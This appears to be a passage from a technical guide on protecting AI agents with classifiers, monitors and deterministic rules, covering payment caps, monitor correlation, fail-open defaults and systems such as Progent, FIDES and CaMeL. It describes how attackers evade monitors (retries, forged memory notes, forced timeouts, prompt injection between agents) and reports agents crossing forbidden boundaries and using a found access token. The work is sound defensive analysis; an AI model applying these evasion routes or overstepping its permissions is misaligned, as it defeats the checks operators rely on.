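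Limiting the number of attempts reduces an attacker's chances, but it is hard to guarantee by how much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 6.7% chance, and a limit of three attempts would lower the attacker's overall chance from 50% to 19%.

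Real attempts are not independent, as Jawad and colleagues found when they gave an attacker up to 100 tries at each example. A prompt they optimised without a risk limit missed 37% of attacks on a single try and about 80% within 40 tries. A prompt certified at a 10% limit missed 2% on a single try and no more than 7% within 100. If the tries had been independent, 100 of them would have raised 2% to about 87%. However, the certified prompt allowed only 58% of safe inputs, and its certificate doesn't cover repeated tries. An attacker who learned more from each refusal might have done better.

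A limit on attempts gives little protection if the attacker can practise on a copy of the monitor, or if the operator can't tell which attempts come from the same person. For example, an outsider who plants text on many web pages may never appear in the logs as a repeat attacker.

Checks on facts that an attacker can't change are more reliable. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested defences against forged notes in an agent's memory, such as a false record that a safety step is complete. One defence was a detector that judged the notes' wording. Once the attacker knew what it looked for, at least 98% of attacks on two GPT-4o models succeeded with or without it. When the system instead checked whether the recorded event had happened, none of 300 attacks succeeded on either model.

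*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) goes further and proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action in its system. Adaptive attackers failed in all 12 attempts. Twelve failures alone would be consistent with a success rate as high as 22%, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

Limiting what an allowed action can do also caps the damage from a miss. Suppose the assistant can read at most 10 customers' records in each task and keeps nothing between tasks. With Singh's monitoring rule, a reference rate of 5% and 1,000 planned tasks, at most 136 tasks can end in a leak (50 at the reference rate plus an excess of 86). At most 1,360 records can therefore leak, however the attacker adapts and whatever the gate's miss rate, provided the operator learns of each leak before the next task starts. Restricting the assistant to one record per task would lower the maximum to 136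 records.

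## How should a classifier's verdict be combined with deterministic rules?

Most agents are safest when they run an action only if the rules and the classifier both allow it. The rules then limit the damage from any sequence of actions, however badly the classifier performs, and the classifier catches some of the dangerous actions that the rules permit. Other arrangements block less work, but each weakens a guarantee.

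### Which policies a rule can enforce

A gate on emails and payments can't undo them, so it must recognise a violation before it happens, using only the proposed action and the record of past actions. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterwards. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy without ever blocking a compliant action if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can always determine whether the next action would violate it.

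One half of the proof shows how to build the gate, which records the actions that have run and blocks any action that would complete a violation. Blocking has no outside effect, so it never causes a violation.

No gate can enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A payment without a confirmation isn't yet a violation, because the confirmation could still come. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, but if the gate blocks it, it may have stopped a payment that somebody was about to confirm. An operator could instead require the confirmation before the payment, which a gate can enforce.

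All three of the assistant's policies are safety properties. A program can enforce the daily cap and the revocation policy exactly, but the personal-data policy fails the second condition because no program can always determine whether an email contains personal data. Ray's theorem covers that policy only if the gate can consult an oracle that is never wrong, and a classifier used in place of the oracle can make mistakes.

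Exact enforcement also depends on the rule's inputs. If the agent can edit the file of running totals, or pay through a second tool whose payments aren't counted, it can exceed the cap. The rule itself may also be wrong, and software can't always detect this. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether that set would ever block anything. The check is possible for a simpler rule language whose counters only go up, which is enough for caps, quotas and revocation.

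### Four arrangements

Suppose that a set of rules and a classifier both examine each action. The guarantees that remain depend on what happens when they disagree.

| Arrangement | What remains of the rules' guarantee | What remains of the classifier's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | All of it | All of it |
| A rule's "allow" skips the classifier | All of it | A limit only for actions that reach the classifier |
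| The classifier can override a rule's "deny" | Nothing beyond the classifier's own accuracy | A limit only if calibration included denied actions |
| A classifier's "block" goes to a person | All of it, if the person can't override the rules | A limit that depends on the person's mistakes |

When either the classifier or the rules can block an action, every action that runs has passed the rules, which take into account everything that ran before it. So no sequence of actions can break the rules, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier. The limit on the classifier's miss rate also holds for the combined system, since adding the rules never lets through a dangerous action that the classifier would have blocked.

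This argument requires the rules to use a record of what actually ran. Suppose a rule demands an identity check before any payment, and the program records the check as done when the agent proposes it. If the classifier then blocks the check, a later payment will pass the rule although no check took place. When a rule caps total spending, the program also has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, if the agent has already sent a plumber $420 and proposes two $60 transfers at once, each could pass a $500 cap because it would bring the total to $480, although together they bring it to $540.

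Skipping the classifier when a rule allows an action can be harmless. The email gate already does this, because the policy permits sending personal data to approved recipients. Once the program finds the address on the approved list, the classifier has nothing left to check, and skipping it avoids false blocks.

A rule that allows actions merely because they are usually safe can add misses, because the classifier never checks the exempted actions. Suppose the operator exempts emails of fewer than 50 words, and 20% of leaks are that short. If the classifier misses 5% of the longer leaks, the overall miss rate is 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%. Auto mode's exemption for edits to project files, described earlier, carries this kind of risk.

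If the classifier can override a rule's "deny", a $500 payment cap no longer limits losses, because an attacker who finds a convincing excuse can take any amount. A cap the classifier can't waive may block a legitimate payment, such as $800 to a plumber for a burst pipe. The user can then raise the cap for a day, which changes the rule through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

If a person reviews the classifier's blocks, they may overturn most of the correct ones. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode alone allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 937, but testers approved 800 of those. If the testers had made the final decision on each block, 87% of the dangerous commands would have run. They might have taken more care if they had seen only flagged commands, each with a warning, so 87% is probably too high. Ray's theorem extends to human review only if the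 reviewer never approves a violation.

### A spending cap with a classifier inside it

Payments are a clear example of what each check contributes. Suppose an account holds $8,000, and on 2% of days an attacker takes over the assistant and tries once to send as much as possible to a single recipient account. The classifier misses 10% of such attempts. For simplicity, assume the assistant makes no other payments to the recipient account.

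| Protection | Expected loss per day | Largest possible loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $160 | $8,000 |
| Classifier only | $16 | $8,000 |
| $500 cap only | $10 | $500 |
| Both | $1 | $500 |

The cap limits the loss to $500 even if the classifier misses everything. The classifier then lowers the expected loss from $10 to $1, but it can't lower the maximum, because it may miss any given attempt.

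The cap matters more if the attacker can retry. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected loss then rises to $144 with the classifier alone, but only to $9 with both the classifier and the cap.

The assistant's actual policy caps transfers to each recipient, so an attacker with ten accounts could take $5,000 in a day. The operator would need a second cap on the daily total, or a list of approved recipients. The caps also reset each morning, so the theft could continue until somebody notices it and revokes the assistant's access.

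The harm from disclosing personal data is harder to cap. A program can limit the number of customer records in an email if the records have a recognisable format, but a single sentence disclosing that a tenant is on dialysis is enough to cause the full harm.

### Combining several monitors

If two monitors each miss 10% of leaks, the share that gets past both depends on how much their misses overlap. It is 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10%, the same as with one monitor, if they miss exactly the same leaks.

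Ray gives bounds that hold for any relationship between the mistakes, known as Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For *k* monitors with miss rates *β*₁, …, *β*ₖ and false-block rates *α*₁, …, *α*ₖ, a gate that blocks when any monitor flags an action satisfies

max(0, *β*₁ + … + *β*ₖ − (*k* − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ smallest *β*ᵢ

largest *α*ᵢ ≤ joint false-block rate ≤ min(1, *α*₁ + … + *α*ₖ).

The same reasoning covers a gate that blocks only when both of two monitors agree. These are the results for two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 2% of safe ones:

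| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, either can block | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| False blocks, either can block | 2% | 3.96% | 4% |
| Misses, both must agree | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| False blocks, both must agree | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |

Without further evidence, a second monitor with the power to block is not guaranteed to reduce misses and may double the false blocks. A third or fourth monitor has the same problem. Two monitors that use the same language model with different prompts seem especially likely to miss the same cases.

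The operator can account for correlation between two monitors' misses by testing the monitors together as a single gate. If at least one monitor catches each of 59 independent leaks, the calculation for a test with no misses limits the monitors' joint miss rate to 5% at 95% confidence, however correlated the misses are. The operator can also take the higher of the two scores for each action and calibrate one threshold in the usual way.

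The arithmetic changes if each check covers a different danger, because any single failure can then cause harm. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs several such checks because the relevant facts become available at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's policies. Another checks the surroundings and finds that one room is closed for a medical procedure. A third controls the robot's movements as it drives.

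If each of three layers fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 3%, however the failures depend on each other. Bensalem and colleagues consider three layers the minimum for any agent, which seems too strong, since an email assistant doesn't need the layer that controls movement. Timing still matters for an email assistant, though. A recipient may leave the approved list between the first draft and sending, so the program should check the list last.

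### When a check fails to answer

Monitors sometimes crash or time out, so the gate needs a default, either allowing the action (failing open) or blocking it (failing closed).

Suppose the monitor times out on 2% of all emails and misses 5% of the leaks it does score. A gate that fails open has a miss rate of 2% + 98% × 5%, or 6.9%. One that fails closed has a miss rate of 4.9%, but if the monitor normally blocks 2% of safe emails, the false-block rate rises to about 4%. If an attacker can make the monitor time out at will, a gate that fails open will miss every leak, while one that fails closed will block every email instead.

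Operators can apply the same principle to rules by blocking anything that no rule covers. A new tool is then unavailable until somebody writes a rule for it, so a dangerous one is blocked even before anybody notices the danger.

Blocking is not always safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues) points out that when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, a guardrail that simply refuses the next command can cause a crash. Milder versions of this problem occur in office work. For example, if an assistant has cancelled a hotel booking and the gate blocks the replacement, the user is left without a room.

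Control engineers deal with this by shielding, in which a safety filter replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. The filter consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for switching between them. In principle, the monitor works out how close the system would come to failure if it did its best to stay safe from now on:

*V*(*z*) = max over policies *π* of min over times *t* of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ).

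Here *z* is the agent's current representation of the world, *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, and *ℓ* is the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. If *V*(*z*) is at least zero, some course of action avoids failure. The filter allows the agent's actions until one would make *V* negative, and then the fallback policy takes over.

The filter accounts for an action's future effects, unlike a rule that checks only the present. Suppose a user has $1,300 and needs to keep $1,000 for rent, and the assistant proposes a subscription that costs $50 a week for eight weeks and can't be cancelled. A rule about the current balance allows the subscription because the first payment leaves $1,250. The filter blocks it because all eight payments would reduce the balance to $900.

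An exact filter keeps the system safe forever if it starts in a safe state, but calculating *V* requires knowing how the world responds to every action, which Bensalem and colleagues consider unrealistic for language-model agents. Pandya and colleagues instead train a small language model to estimate *V* from simulated driving and shopping. They report better safety and task performance than guardrails that only block. However, a learned estimate can be wrong, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

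Ray proves that, for deterministic rules, substituting a safe action for a forbidden one doesn't let a gate enforce any additional policies. But substitution can make each block less disruptive.

### Advice instead of a block

A monitor can also give its verdict to the agent as advice. To reduce needless refusals, *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds the monitor's label and a short explanation to the user's request and lets the main model decide how to respond. In the paper's tests, the safety model Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of harmful requests but also 43% of harmless ones, which it would have refused as a hard gate. The paper's own monitor flagged 86% of harmful requests and about 5% of harmless ones. The advice adds an estimated 2% to 10% to the total response time.

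However, a limit on the monitor's miss rate doesn't limit the harm if the agent can ignore its warnings. If the monitor misses 5% of leaks and the agent ignores 20% of its warnings, 24% of leaks get through. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions may ignore nearly all the warnings.

Written rules in an agent's instructions are also only advice. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a one-page file of rules and placed a gate that used no language model between the agents and a simulated service. With the gate, agents tried to cross a forbidden boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all 11 of those requests. Without it, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused 3 of them.

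The experiment can't show how well the rules file works by itself, because a scripting error left the gate on in the relevant runs. The file may have helped, since one agent used an access token it had found in all five runs without the file, while no such token reached the service in five runs with it. But the file also cut another agent's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because the agent followed a line in the file that conflicted with its task.

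Advice seems most useful below the blocking threshold. If the gate blocks at 0.60, the operator could attach a warning to emails scoring between 0.30 and 0.60 and ask the agent to reconsider before sending them. The warning doesn't change the gate's verdict on any email, so it doesn't weaken the hard limit as long as the agent's later leaks still resemble the calibration examples.

### Writing rules for each task

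Operators can write such checks in rule systems built for agents. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could be triggered by any transfer, test whether the amount exceeds $200, and require the user's confirmation if it does. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in more than 90% of code-agent cases.

A fixed set of rules fits some tasks badly. An assistant needs to send email when the user asks it to send Alice an update, but not when the user asks it to summarize unread messages. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task. The policy lists the tools the task needs and the permitted values of their arguments, and an ordinary program checks every call against it. "Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules, and the program blocks any call that matches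 neither.

The policy may have to change as the agent learns more. If the user asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email, and an attacker may have written part of that email. Progent compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver that can prove whether the new policy permits anything extra. A policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while a policy that adds permissions needs approval.

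With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of the policy. When the initial policy was kept throughout the task, the success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Expansions made up 6% of policy updates, so the reviewer had far less to read than someone who approves every action.

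The remaining 1.0% shows that a deterministic check can enforce a bad policy perfectly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them. Automatic approval also effectively lets a model override a "deny". Progent's strongest guarantee is that permissions can't grow without approval, which provides little protection if the approver always agrees.

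An organisation can also add fixed rules that apply to every task. If a fixed rule forbids a call, the task policy can't permit it, and if a fixed rule allows a call, Progent skips the task policy. If no fixed rule mentions a call, the task policy decides, whereas the fixed rules alone would block it. Shi and colleagues' claim that the combination never permits more than the fixed rules alone therefore isn't quite right by their own definitions. The organisation needs an explicit "forbid" rule for any call that must never happen.

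### Rules about where data came from

Some rules can track the sources of an email's contents instead of interpreting its meaning. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part was, and only people who may read every part may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

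Before each tool call, a program checks the labels. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action, and allows an email only if every recipient has permission to read everything in it. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context by storing it in variables. A second model without tools can read a variable and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which makes it hard for a planted instruction to reach the main model.

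With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 16% more tasks than a simple design under the same kind of policy checks when both used OpenAI's o1 model. The formal guarantee covers direct flows of data, so an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The model can also misunderstand the user even when all the data is trusted.

Labels would turn part of the assistant's personal-data policy into an exact rule. If the customer spreadsheet is labeled "approved recipients only", the program can refuse to send the new accountant anything that came from it, however the assistant rewords it. But the program would also refuse to send the harmless summary of order totals, because the totals came from the same spreadsheet. And the rule would let through the sentence about the tenant's dialysis if the user typed it into a request, because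 text in a request normally counts as public. A classifier might judge both emails correctly, though it could also make either mistake.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text while the program runs. That text can change a value or affect which of the program's steps run, but it can't add a step. To control the values, CaMeL records where each one came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's policies are short Python functions that use these records to allow or deny each tool call.

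*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent had included untrusted text in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. CaMeL's guarantee therefore covered each agent separately but not the system as a whole. An extended version that sends data and instructions through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%.

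On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5, one of the strong models, had resisted every attack in the attack test without CaMeL, so the benefit for that model was a guarantee against attacks outside the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that other testers have found successful attacks on every frontier model they examined.

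### What lies inside the boundary

Many security researchers consider deterministic rules the only real security boundary. A classifier's miss rate applies only to the population of actions it was measured on, and an attacker can choose actions outside it. Costa and colleagues argue that banking and medicine need deterministic guarantees for this reason. The evidence on adaptive attackers supports their argument, at least where a single miss would be intolerable.

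A rule guarantees only what it states, which may not be what the operator wants. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested security settings in six coding agents, all with the same underlying model. Lists of permitted or forbidden commands reduced attack success with little harm to legitimate work. Some attacks still succeeded because an allowed command or tool could have the same effect as a forbidden one. Broader restrictions left fewer gaps but stopped more work. Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8% and lowered the agents' utility score by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8% and lowered the score by 34.0 points.

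Rules also can't express everything a user means. When a user asks an agent to cancel "my stale job", a rule can limit it to cancelling jobs, but choosing the right job takes judgement. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. The purchase is within the budget and from an approved shop, so it breaks no rule.

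An operator can therefore choose the rules by considering what would happen if the classifier missed every harmful action they allow. If a $500 loss is bearable, a classifier with a 10% miss rate is a useful addition to the cap. If the assistant handles medical records and a single leak would be unacceptable, the operator can forbid all email to people who aren't on the approved list. This rule enforces the personal-data policy exactly, without a classifier, as long as email is the assistant's only way to send data out. The new accountant then gets no summary, not even the order totals, until a person adds the address to the list.
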